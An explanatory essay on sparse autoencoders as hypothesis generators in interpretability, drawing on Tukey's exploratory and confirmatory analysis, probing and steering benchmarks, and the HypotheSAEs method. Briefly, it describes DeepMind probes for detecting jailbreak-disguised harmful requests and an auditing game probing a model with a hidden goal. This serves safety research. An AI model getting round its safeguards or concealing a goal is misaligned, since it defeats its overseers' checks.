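# Judging sparse autoencoders as hypothesis generators: exploratory and confirmatory analysis in interpretability

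## What exploratory and confirmatory analysis are, and what a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that breaks the internal activity of another neural network, or a numerical representation of a text, into thousands of separate features. People can name many of these features in a few words, such as "protest", "cats" or "the Byzantine Empire". Sparse autoencoders became popular in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and researchers have since applied them to news headlines, political speeches and biological data. They perform poorly compared with simple methods when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. Some researchers therefore recommend using them instead to find concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

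In that job a sparse autoencoder is a hypothesis generator. It produces a list of candidate claims, which somebody then has to test by other means. Statisticians call the first step exploratory analysis and the second confirmatory analysis. Exploratory analysis searches data for patterns that nobody specified beforehand. Confirmatory analysis tests a claim, fixed beforehand, on data that wasn't used to form it. The terms come largely from John Tukey (1915–2000), an American statistician who worked at Princeton University and Bell Laboratories.

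### Tukey's case for exploration

Although Tukey championed looser analysis, he also helped lead the work on multiple comparisons that began in the late 1940s. That work produced formal methods for testing many hypotheses at once while limiting false positives. According to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), these methods suit a researcher who plans all the tests in advance and adjusts the significance thresholds accordingly. Scientists often cannot plan that way because they do not know which tests they will think of once they see the data. One alternative is to stop aiming for near-certainty in a single study. Tukey coined the term exploratory data analysis for such studies, on the understanding that nobody would take a promising result seriously as science until later studies confirmed it.

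Tukey (1962) separated indications from conclusions in *The Future of Data Analysis*, before the idea had its current name. He wrote that physicists are used to "praying over" their data, which means going through the same measurements from many points of view and treating whatever turns up as something to test in another experiment. He wanted every field to have this freedom in addition to, not in place of, the preplanned analysis of preselected questions. In return, researchers must not demand that the observations that suggest an idea also prove it.

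Tukey warned against presenting an indication as a conclusion, but also against discarding one because it falls short of statistical significance, since a weak pattern may still deserve a follow-up study. He held that analysts should be willing to err "moderately often", so that inadequate evidence would more often suggest the right answer. This makes sense only if there is a second stage to catch the errors.

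On this view, exploration supplies the question. Tukey's best-known maxim is that an approximate answer to the right question is better than an exact answer to the wrong one. In *We need both exploratory and confirmatory*, Tukey (1980) adds that ideas come from previous exploration more often than from "lightning strokes". He describes exploration as an attitude, a flexibility and a reliance on display, not a bundle of techniques. Display mattered to him because a graph can show people something they were not looking for.

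Between those two papers came the textbook of 1977. Tukey, in *Exploratory Data Analysis*, calls the activity "detective work", and *Exploration, Confirmation, and Replication in the Same Observational Study* (2025) completes the comparison: confirmatory analysis is the trial of the hypotheses that the detective brings in. A detective may follow a hunch or a rumour. A court should not convict on one. Tukey's own tools were simple, mostly arithmetic and plots that a student could draw by hand, and they rested on a single equation:

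$$\text{data} = \text{fit} + \text{residual}.$$

The fit is the analyst's description of the data so far, and the residual is everything it leaves out. The analyst looks for more structure in the residual, adds it to the description, and repeats the process. In a 1993 lecture, Tukey listed among the book's novelties a willingness to notice some things that had happened by chance, along with things that persist. Exploration as he practised it does not distinguish between the two.

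Tukey wrote in 1980 that "Neither exploratory nor confirmatory is sufficient alone" (quoted in Hagen 2018, *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science*). Exploration alone leaves accidents mixed in with real patterns, which is why confirmation is needed, but confirmation can't start without exploration. A properly confirmatory study usually has a single main question, which its design, data collection, monitoring and analysis must all help to specify. Researchers have to choose the population, measuring instrument, sample size and statistical model before the data arrive, and choosing well depends on having looked hard at earlier data. Preregistration, a dated and fixed record of these choices, is the modern way of holding researchers to them.

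*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) distinguishes exploratory from confirmatory work by when the researcher specifies the hypothesis and which data they use. Exploratory work may draw on any data, while confirmatory work often requires new data. This is the distinction that matters for a hypothesis generator, and it does not depend on technique. A graph can be confirmatory if someone wrote down beforehand what it would have to show, and a p-value is exploratory if the analyst computed it for a pattern they had already noticed in the same data. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, rejects the contrast in *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing* (2025). He argues that people associate confirmatory analysis with p-values and exploratory analysis with graphs, but that both check a model against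 data. This seems right about techniques, but it does not remove the difference in timing and data.

### Why the data that suggested a claim cannot test it

Bode's law, an eighteenth-century rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, is a small example of the difficulty. The rule starts with the series 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, doubling after the 3. Adding 4 to each number and dividing by 10 gives values close to the planets' distances, in multiples of the Earth's.

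| Body | Distance by the rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (discovered 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus (discovered 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (discovered 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

When the rule first appeared, astronomers knew only the six planets from Mercury to Saturn, and it fits all six to within about 5 per cent. That fit is almost no evidence for the rule, because its inventors already knew the six distances and were free to choose the doubling, the 3, the 4, a first term of 0 where a doubling series would have 1.5, and an empty place between Mars and Jupiter. If another rule had fitted better, it would have become the law instead. The fit would therefore have been about as good whether or not planet formation makes the distances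 double.

Formal significance tests have the same problem. A test calculates how often data would fit a claim this well by luck alone, assuming that the claim did not come from the same data. Suppose an analyst tries a hundred worthless rules on one dataset, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of passing by accident. About five will pass, and the best of them will look stronger than it is. According to Hagen, confirmatory analysis can separate signal from noise in a sample only if the researcher specified the supposed signal independently of that sample.

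Ceres, Uranus and Neptune could test Bode's law because the law was not derived from them. Ceres and Uranus were close to their predicted distances, but Neptune was far off. No more planets were then available for testing, and the question remained largely unsettled. Tukey used the term "uncomfortable science" for cases like this, in which a researcher must draw an inference from a limited sample and, because no further sample from the same causes is available, must use the same data for exploration and confirmation. Tukey warns in his textbook that even after seeing a very good fit, "we dare not believe that we have found a natural law".

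*Inferactive data analysis* (2017) describes the classical scheme for confirming an exploratory finding when a second sample is possible. An analyst explores the first dataset and reports a promising test, and the scientist then repeats the experiment under identical conditions and applies that test to the new results. Splitting one large sample into a part for exploring and a part for confirming imitates this scheme without a second experiment. Some datasets are too valuable to use only for exploration. *Exploration, Confirmation, and Replication in the Same Observational Study* considers one such dataset, a long-running survey unusually well suited to studying how unwanted pregnancy affects mothers in later life. It develops a two-team procedure for carrying out exploration, confirmation and replication within that single dataset.

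Interpretability researchers rarely have as much trouble getting new data as planetary astronomers do, because they can run a language model on new text at any time and record its internal activity. Researchers studying a closed archive, such as the speeches of one past Congress, are closer to the astronomers' position because they can't collect more of it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its own input. The account here follows the primer in Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts. The input is a list of $D$ numbers, written $\mathbf{x}$. It may be the internal representation that a language model computes for one token (a word or a piece of a word), or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that stands for a longer stretch of text such as a headline.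 The encoder turns $\mathbf{x}$ into a second list, $\mathbf{z}$, and the decoder turns $\mathbf{z}$ into a reconstruction of the input, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction loss small over many inputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

This is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. Training would be pointless if the network could copy the input unchanged, so the designer has to add a constraint. An ordinary autoencoder makes $\mathbf{z}$ much shorter than $\mathbf{x}$, which forces the network to compress. In a sparse autoencoder, $\mathbf{z}$ has $M$ entries, where $M$ may exceed $D$, the number of entries in $\mathbf{x}$, but only a few of them can be nonzero for any one input. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a feature, and its value for a given input is its activation.

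One way to get sparsity is to add a penalty $\lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$ to the loss. The penalty grows with the total size of the activations, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them to zero. A now common alternative, TopK, sets the number directly:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})\big),$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} .$$

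The encoder subtracts an offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$ from the input, multiplies by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $M$ rows and $D$ columns, and adds a second offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$. This gives one score for each feature. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, with $K$ far smaller than $M$. ReLU then sets any negative scores among those $K$ to zero. The designer chooses $M$ and $K$, and the matrices and offsets are learned in training.

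In a toy case with five features and $K = 2$, scores of 0.3, 2.1, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.1 give $\mathbf{z} = (0,\ 2.1,\ 0,\ 1.2,\ 0)$. The decoder multiplies the second column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by 2.1 and the fourth by 1.2, then adds the two results and the offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Each column is a fixed pattern of $D$ numbers that belongs to one feature. The network thus describes every input as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock, plus whatever the sum fails to capture. This is Tukey's equation again, with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as the incomplete fit and $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as the residual.

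The loss does not reward features for being meaningful, so the expectation that people will be able to name them rests on a guess about the data. A large body of text touches on many concepts, but one sentence contains only a few, so a description limited to a few patterns at a time will tend to give each concept its own pattern. Peng and colleagues report that this often works. It is useful because the individual neurons of a language model tend to respond to many unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to read one by one.

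The patterns an autoencoder can find also depend on the data the researcher gives it. Feest and Devezer (2025), writing about exploratory research in general, warn that people who restrict exploration to data analysis risk taking the data as given and neglecting how they were produced. The warning applies here because an autoencoder given only headlines will capture only the ways headlines differ.

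### From activations to a label

Training produces thousands of features that have numbers but no names. To name one, the researcher collects texts on which its activation is high and texts on which it is low. The researcher then gives both groups to a language model, asks what the texts in the first group have in common, and uses the answer as the feature's label.

For example, Peng and colleagues list headlines that activate one feature of an autoencoder trained on news headlines, including "Sometimes Silence Is The Best Form Of Protest", a question about why Mexicans are out on the streets, and a report of Baltimore clergy marching peacefully during riots. The language model labeled the feature "Protests or actions of dissent", which is a sensible summary but still a guess. The list also includes "This May Be the Most Important Battle Of Our Times", which need not be about a protest. The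 feature might track something broader, such as calls to take a stand, and the language model might have labeled it that way if it had been given different example texts.

Labels therefore need checking, and language models do much of that too. A model reads a fresh selection of texts and marks whether each one has the stated concept, without seeing the activations. The researcher then measures how well the marks agree with the feature's activations. If the model finds protest in most of the high-activation headlines and in few of the others, the label describes the feature well. Some labels are more interesting than others. An autoencoder trained on Congressional speeches produced both "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress" and "A person named Katie or Kathryn".

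A good agreement score shows what the feature responds to, but not whether protest headlines attract more readers or whether a language model relies on the concept when it writes an answer. The sparse autoencoder produced the concept through training, without anyone proposing it first. In what Peng and colleagues call concept bottleneck models, whose units also stand for concepts, an expert or a language model lists the concepts before training. They use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher could not have said beforehand which concept would answer the question. The concept itself may be a familiar one, such as surprise.

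A list of labelled features is therefore exploratory by both of the usual criteria. No hypothesis came before the data, and researchers often notice patterns in the same texts that shaped the features. Like a page of Tukey's plots, the list mixes accidents with lasting regularities, though here software finds the features and a language model labels them. Tukey thought confirmatory analysis was easier to computerise than exploratory analysis, but sparse autoencoders have automated a good part of the exploratory work. If a researcher sees that headlines with a high protest activation drew more clicks, that is only an indication in Tukey's 1962 sense until it is tested on headlines that weren't used to find it.

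## Deciding whether a sparse autoencoder should be judged by what it discovers

Researchers usually evaluate a tool by giving it a task with known answers and comparing its score with a simpler baseline method's. Sparse autoencoders have mostly done badly in such comparisons. In a paper first posted in June 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Peng and colleagues argue that these comparisons used the wrong kind of task, because they tested work on known concepts rather than discovery.

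### The failures on known concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested detection on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they ran the texts through the language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded its internal activity at the last token. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the answer from that activity. The baseline probes used the activity directly, while the sparse autoencoder probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

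The team had reason to expect the features to help. If each feature stands for one concept, a probe restricted to a few features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training texts. This should matter most when the data are poor, so they also trained probes on as few as two examples, on unbalanced mixtures of "yes" and "no" examples, on examples with some wrong answers, and on texts that differed systematically from the test texts.

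Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and scores it once on separate test data. If they had instead reported the best test score among many probes, the method with the most variants would have had an unfair advantage. They asked whether the practitioner's test score rises when sparse autoencoder probes are added to the options. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked such a probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The probes gave no meaningful improvement with scarce or imbalanced data either. Validation data is misleading when labels are wrong or the test texts differ from the training texts, so in those cases the team compared a sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, which did better on average.

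One of the shifted tasks was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random "yes" text above a random "no" text, so 0.5 is guessing.) When the team translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The feature responded to the English words but not the French ones, which a reader could not have known from its label.

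Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced a similar advantage, but only against a weak baseline. Their sparse autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets when both used only the last token. The figure rose to 19.6 per cent when the sparse autoencoder probes could use every token, and fell back to 8.7 per cent when the baseline could too. In an informal account, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team write that promising results for sparse autoencoders kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline. This discouraged them because they had wanted the method to succeed.

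Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection. Steering means changing a language model's internal activity so that its answers bring in a chosen concept. They sampled 500 concepts for each task from the published labels of a family of sparse autoencoders called Gemma Scope, and had a language model write a training set of 144 examples for each concept, half of them containing it. The detection test included hard cases, in which a word related to the concept appears in another sense. In the steering test an LLM judge, a language model that grades texts, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it brought in the concept ($c$), how well it followed the user's instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

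$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't get a high score by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" in every sentence.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. It subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average activity on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either steering or detection.

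Peng and colleagues think there were basic reasons to expect both results. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ holds less information about a text than the original activity $\mathbf{x}$, so a probe on the features is at a disadvantage. And developers train language models to follow instructions, which makes a plain request hard to beat.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team reported a test of probes for detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A plain linear probe was almost perfect on both. A probe on one autoencoder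 feature could not fit even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 features did well on similar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ also did worse on the new prompts than one on $\mathbf{x}$, which suggests that some of the information about harmful intent was in the residual that the autoencoder discards.

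After this, the team deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues call their own result disheartening but not enough by itself to justify the change. They also cite the probing and steering failures, and a failed attempt to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge. They reason that if sparse autoencoders were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which the method beats baselines. The reports are not wholly independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both DeepMind's test and the study of 113 tasks. The team still expected sparse autoencoders to help with exploratory debugging, where a model does something odd and nobody knows why.

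### The case for a different standard

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they say little about discovery. Their argument has four premises:

1. Where sparse autoencoders failed, the concept was an input. The researcher named it beforehand and asked the tool to detect it, add it or remove it.
2. Where they succeeded, the concept was an output. The researcher asked which concepts predict clicks on headlines, or which concepts a language model represents while it writes a poem.
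3. The methods that win on known concepts are less able to list unknown ones. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, and a prompt needs its name.
4. A researcher can check a proposed concept without the sparse autoencoder, so an unreliable feature does little harm.

They offer two main successes. One is HypotheSAEs, a method introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* that proposes concepts that predict an outcome such as clicks. In the other, Anthropic researchers used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" became active as soon as the model finished the first line, before it wrote the second line, which ended with "rabbit". This suggested that the model plans its rhymes in advance. The researchers then intervened on the model, and the results supported this idea.

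The argument depends mostly on the claim about checking. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 headlines concern protests, and that the protest feature is active on 60 of those and on 10 others. It is a poor detector because it misses 40 protest headlines and raises 10 false alarms. But a researcher who only wants an idea can read the feature's label, have a language model mark which of the 1,000 headlines concern protests, and compare the clicks of the two groups. The feature's mistakes don't affect that comparison because, as Peng and colleagues put it, the activations are no longer needed once the researcher has the marks.

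### How well the premises hold

Peng and colleagues separated known from unknown concepts after seeing which tasks had gone well. That makes the distinction an exploratory finding, and the results that suggested it can't confirm it, just as the six planets used to devise Bode's law couldn't confirm the law. Other distinctions would fit the results about as well. For example, most of the failures come from large comparisons with strong baselines, while Peng and colleagues mention no rival method when they describe the poem study. Results from cases they didn't list are a better test, and those are mixed.

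Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to find flaws in two datasets. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences. Its activations often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, and many of the disputed sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models on 1,000 CoLA sentences contradicted the label in 25 per cent of cases. Another feature revealed that, in a collection of human and ChatGPT writing, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Nobody had specified either flaw beforehand, so both count as unknown concepts. But the team could also find both flaws with ordinary logistic regression, by examining which texts and tokens it scored highest.

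This tie is weaker evidence against the sparse autoencoder than it looks, because the team used it to find the flaws first and already knew what to look for when they turned to the baseline. In a fair comparison, they would have started both methods without that knowledge. Smith and colleagues also used sparse autoencoder probes and quickly found formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets. They thought they could plausibly have found these by other means given more time. In such cases the advantage may be speed, which is useful but less significant than the ability to find what other methods can't.

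Sparse autoencoders have also had some success on known concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that AxBench had used badly labelled features. They matched features to the tags that users give to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball", and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. Steering then performed almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting. Their procedure discards features that seem unlikely to steer well and keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result is better evidence about the best features than about the average one. It also needs labelled data, which a sparse autoencoder is supposed to make unnecessary. Peng and colleagues acknowledge other positive results of this kind and do not rule out more. Their argument is compatible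 with such results, because it needs only a comparative advantage in discovery. But if better labels can improve steering this much, the labels in common use are often poor, and generating hypotheses depends on labels even more than steering does.

A more serious difficulty is that language models, unlike probes, can list unknown concepts. A researcher can give a language model a few hundred headlines with their click counts and ask what distinguishes the popular ones. Peng and colleagues class the concepts that a language model lists for a concept bottleneck model as known beforehand. But their definition of "unknown" depends only on what the researcher could have specified, so a language model can propose concepts just as unknown as those from a sparse autoencoder, and the two methods are alternatives for the same task.

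A sparse autoencoder may still generate better hypotheses than a prompted language model. It processes every text in a collection, however large, whereas a language model can use only what fits into its prompt and may favour explanations that already sound plausible. But a language model needs no training on the collection and can propose combinations of ideas that no single feature captures. Only direct comparisons can settle which method works better. HypotheSAEs beat prompting in its own tests, but those tests used particular datasets and a particular language model, and prompting improves with each new generation of models.

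Testing the candidates on a list can also reject a false claim that a feature suggests, but it can't reveal a true claim that never reached the list. Suppose, in the headline example, that protest headlines draw clicks from 3 per cent of viewers and all others from 2 per cent. With the feature described above, headlines that activate it average 2.86 per cent and the rest 2.04, so most of the real one-percentage-point difference remains visible. If the feature is instead active on only 10 of the 100 protest headlines and on 60 others, the averages become 2.14 and 2.10. A researcher who ranks features by how well they predict clicks will pass over this one, and so won't test whether protest headlines draw more clicks.

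Such losses may be common. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes an experiment on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, though their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The share recovered from real text may be higher or lower. But a low reconstruction loss does not show that the list of candidates is nearly complete, so a researcher who finds nothing about protest on the list should not conclude that protest has no effect.

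False leads also take work to rule out. Marking 2,000 headlines for each of 50 candidate concepts takes 100,000 judgements, which a language model can make for little money. In biology, researchers have used sparse autoencoders to suggest which features of a protein make it stable at high temperatures, and someone may have to make the protein to test a suggestion. When each check takes weeks of laboratory work, a generator whose suggestions are mostly wrong can be worse than no generator, because the time would have been better spent testing a specialist's own guesses.

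Hypotheses from a sparse autoencoder are easiest to check without the autoencoder when they are about texts. Anyone can test whether protest headlines draw more clicks, for example, without using a neural network. The claim that a model plans its rhymes is harder to check independently because it concerns what happens inside a network. Peng and colleagues say that it is easy to evaluate whether a supposed addition feature is active during addition, but that check relies on the activation of that same feature. If the feature is misleading, the check can be misleading in the same way. A more independent test would check a prediction about the model's behaviour, such as how the second line changes when a researcher alters the planned rhyme.

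### The debate after DeepMind's decision

Much of this had already come up in the forum comments on DeepMind's report. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, posted there an exchange from X with the interpretability researcher Tom McGrath and with Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who both worked on the report. McGrath defended methods that learn without labelled answers as the only way to learn something new. Nanda replied that the original hopes had been more ambitious. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to find unknown unknowns, represent each one crisply, and ideally break a model's activity down completely. Nanda wrote that finding unknowns was still promising but was a weaker claim on its own, and that the team had tested the other claims.

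Marks doubted that they had. Even a perfect decomposition into readable concepts might not produce probes that work better on new kinds of prompt. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general. Nanda answered that the change of mind was based on several failures together and on known defects of the method, and that the few successes seemed contrived or were cases of discovery. Nanda leaned towards making discovery the field's central focus, but saw good arguments on both sides.

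Another commenter came closer to the later argument of Peng and colleagues. The DeepMind test began with a human concept, harmful intent, and a linear probe trained on clean examples of that concept is close to the ideal tool for finding it. But the model's own concept might be slightly different, and a feature that captured it faithfully would then score lower on the test. The commenter suggested predicting the model's future behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. That would test a feature against what interpretability researchers want to understand, and there would still be a definite answer.

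A member of the DeepMind team, replying to Marks, compared sparse autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without being told what the groups should be. Such methods are good for a first look but inconsistent, with strange omissions and boundaries that a person has to correct. Once there is a hypothesis, a method trained on labelled examples will probably do better. This is close to exploratory analysis in Tukey's sense. The team member agreed that sparse autoencoders could be useful for generating hypotheses but thought it unclear whether they beat the alternatives, especially black-box methods, which need only a model's inputs and outputs, and methods that don't require extensive training up front. This doubt matters most for Peng and colleagues' case, but they say less about it than about any other.

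Marks was content to treat sparse autoencoders as elaborate clustering loosely tied to a model's mechanisms, but disagreed about where the value of interpretability lies. Marks guessed that only about 35 per cent of it comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated, and thought most of the rest comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolate the part that matters.

Marks's example was a classifier that guesses professions from short biographies and relies improperly on gender. If every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman, no labelled example separates gender from profession, so a probe cannot learn the difference. A researcher who can read the autoencoder's features can still find those that concern gender and switch them off. Deleting gendered words later proved about as effective on this task. Marks took this as a sign that the task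 was easier than expected, but kept the general argument. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

The 35 per cent is one researcher's guess about interpretability as a whole, made without any calculation, and not a measurement of sparse autoencoders. It is useful here because it draws attention to a case that the division into known and unknown concepts hides. Gender in the biographies is a known concept, but nobody has the labelled data that a supervised baseline would need. AxBench gave its baselines 144 examples for each concept, and Kantamneni and colleagues always supplied at least a couple, so neither result settles how sparse autoencoders compare when suitable examples don't exist. Judging sparse autoencoders only by their discoveries leaves out their use for known concepts that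 lack labelled data.

### Whether the new standard could excuse any tool

Changing the standard after a run of failures invites suspicion. *Methodological disaster zone*, a satirical verse with commentary on the Stanford website of Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, mocks sparse autoencoder researchers who respond to bad results by making a smaller claim and reframing the work. The suspicion is reasonable, because "it generates hypotheses" is true of almost anything. Suppose that 3 per cent of claims of the form "headlines that mention X draw more clicks" are true. A program that picks X at random from a dictionary will then produce about 30 true claims in every 1,000. If its makers publish only those 30, the program will seem to be good at making discoveries.

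The discovery standard can rule this out only if it is as strict as the one it replaces. Researchers have to count the candidates that failed along with those that passed, set the pass mark before they see the results, and give rival methods the same data and the same budget for follow-up. The random program then scores 3 per cent, and researchers can check whether a sparse autoencoder beats both that score and a well-prompted language model. If it does no better over a reasonable range of problems, its defenders should drop the claim that it is especially good at discovery. Peng and colleagues do not name a result that would make them drop it, which is the weakest part of their case.

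The quiver design would suit this purpose well. The practitioner would have a set of open questions instead of 113 classification tasks, and a kit of generators that already includes prompting, topic models and simple word counts. The test would be whether adding a sparse autoencoder to the kit yields more confirmed claims for the same money. A test of discovery can still use known answers, as long as they are hidden from the people searching. Marks and others did this in an auditing game, in which investigators examined a language model that had a hidden goal. Because the organisers knew the goal, they could tell when a search had missed it, which they could not have learned from checking candidates alone. They could also try other tools on the same problem, and a semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good baseline there too.

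## Turning a feature into a hypothesis that can fail

A strict test of discovery needs candidate hypotheses that can fail. Nobody can check "Feature 112 predicts clicks" without the same autoencoder, and "protest headlines do well" leaves open which headlines count and what doing well means. HypotheSAEs, which Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, is the most fully developed method for turning a feature into a testable claim. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, also proves a limit on how much predictive power a feature can lose when it is put into words.

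### From embeddings to a list of claims

The procedure starts with a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as the star rating of a restaurant review, the party of a speaker in Congress or, in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), whether a machine wrote the text. Movva and colleagues used headlines from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. They paired the most and least successful headlines from each experiment and used which of the two won as the outcome.

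Each headline's embedding is a list of 1,536 numbers. The team trained two autoencoders on these embeddings, one with 256 features (8 active at a time) and one with 32 (4 active at a time), and pooled their features. Smaller autoencoders tend to learn broader concepts. The team used the clicks to choose the sizes, but not to train the autoencoders.

The next step picks the features that predict the outcome. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the list of outcomes for $N$ texts, and $Z$ the table of activations with one row per text and one column per feature. Lasso, a form of regression, looks for a list of weights $\boldsymbol\beta$, one per feature, that minimises

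$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert \mathbf{y} - Z\boldsymbol\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \boldsymbol\beta \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes every nonzero weight, so most weights end up at exactly zero. The team adjusts $\lambda$ until the desired number of features, usually 20, have nonzero weights. For yes-or-no outcomes they use the logistic version, and for headline pairs they use the difference between the two headlines' activations as input. Lasso handles overlapping features well but is slow on large collections. The current software, which Movva, Peng and colleagues document in *HypotheSAEs*, ranks features by their correlation with the outcome by default. Any statistical model can be used to select features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects them while holding other known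 properties of the texts constant.

A language model then labels each surviving feature from ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly. The weak examples are near misses, which help the model write a more exact label than unrelated texts would. The team collects three candidate labels per feature and keeps the one with the best fidelity score, which measures how well the label matches the activations.

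Finally, an LLM judge reads texts not used in the earlier steps and marks whether each one contains the concept. It sees the label and the text but no activations, and is told to answer "No" when uncertain. The researcher then compares these marks, rather than the activations, with the outcomes. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the same precaution when looking for differences between language models' answers.

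### How much a label can lose

The researcher selects a feature for its predictive power but tests its label, so it matters how far apart the two can be. Let $Z = 1$ when the feature is active on a text and $\hat Z = 1$ when the text contains the concept named by the label, with both 0 otherwise. Let $Y$ be the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. The separation score of the concept is the gap between the average outcome with it and without it:

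$$S(\hat Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat Z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat Z = 0]\,\big| .$$

$S(Z)$ is the same gap for the feature. Two shares describe how well the label matches. Precision is the share of texts containing the concept on which the feature is active, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that contain the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* combines them into a measure of mismatch, where lower is better:

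$$\delta(\hat Z, Z) = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall},\ \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat Z = 0],\ \Pr[Z = 0]\}} .$$

Proposition 3.1 in the paper is then

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \delta(\hat Z, Z).$$

So the concept's score is at least $S(Z) - \delta$. A predictive feature with an accurate enough label must give a predictive concept.

This follows from comparing the texts that activate the feature with the texts that contain the concept. The two groups mostly overlap, and their average outcomes can differ only because of texts that are in one group and not the other. Since outcomes lie between 0 and 1, if 5 per cent of a group's texts are outside the overlap, they can change its average by at most 0.05. The full argument shows that the two averages differ by at most $1 - \min\{\text{recall}, \text{precision}\}$. The texts outside the overlap can also create a difference between the average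 outcomes of texts without the concept and texts on which the feature is inactive. If $p$ is the smaller of the two probabilities in the denominator of $\delta$, this second difference is at most $(1-p)/p$ times the first limit. Adding the two limits gives a factor of $1 + (1-p)/p = 1/p$, which is where the denominator comes from. When concepts are rare, $p$ is close to 1 and the second difference hardly matters.

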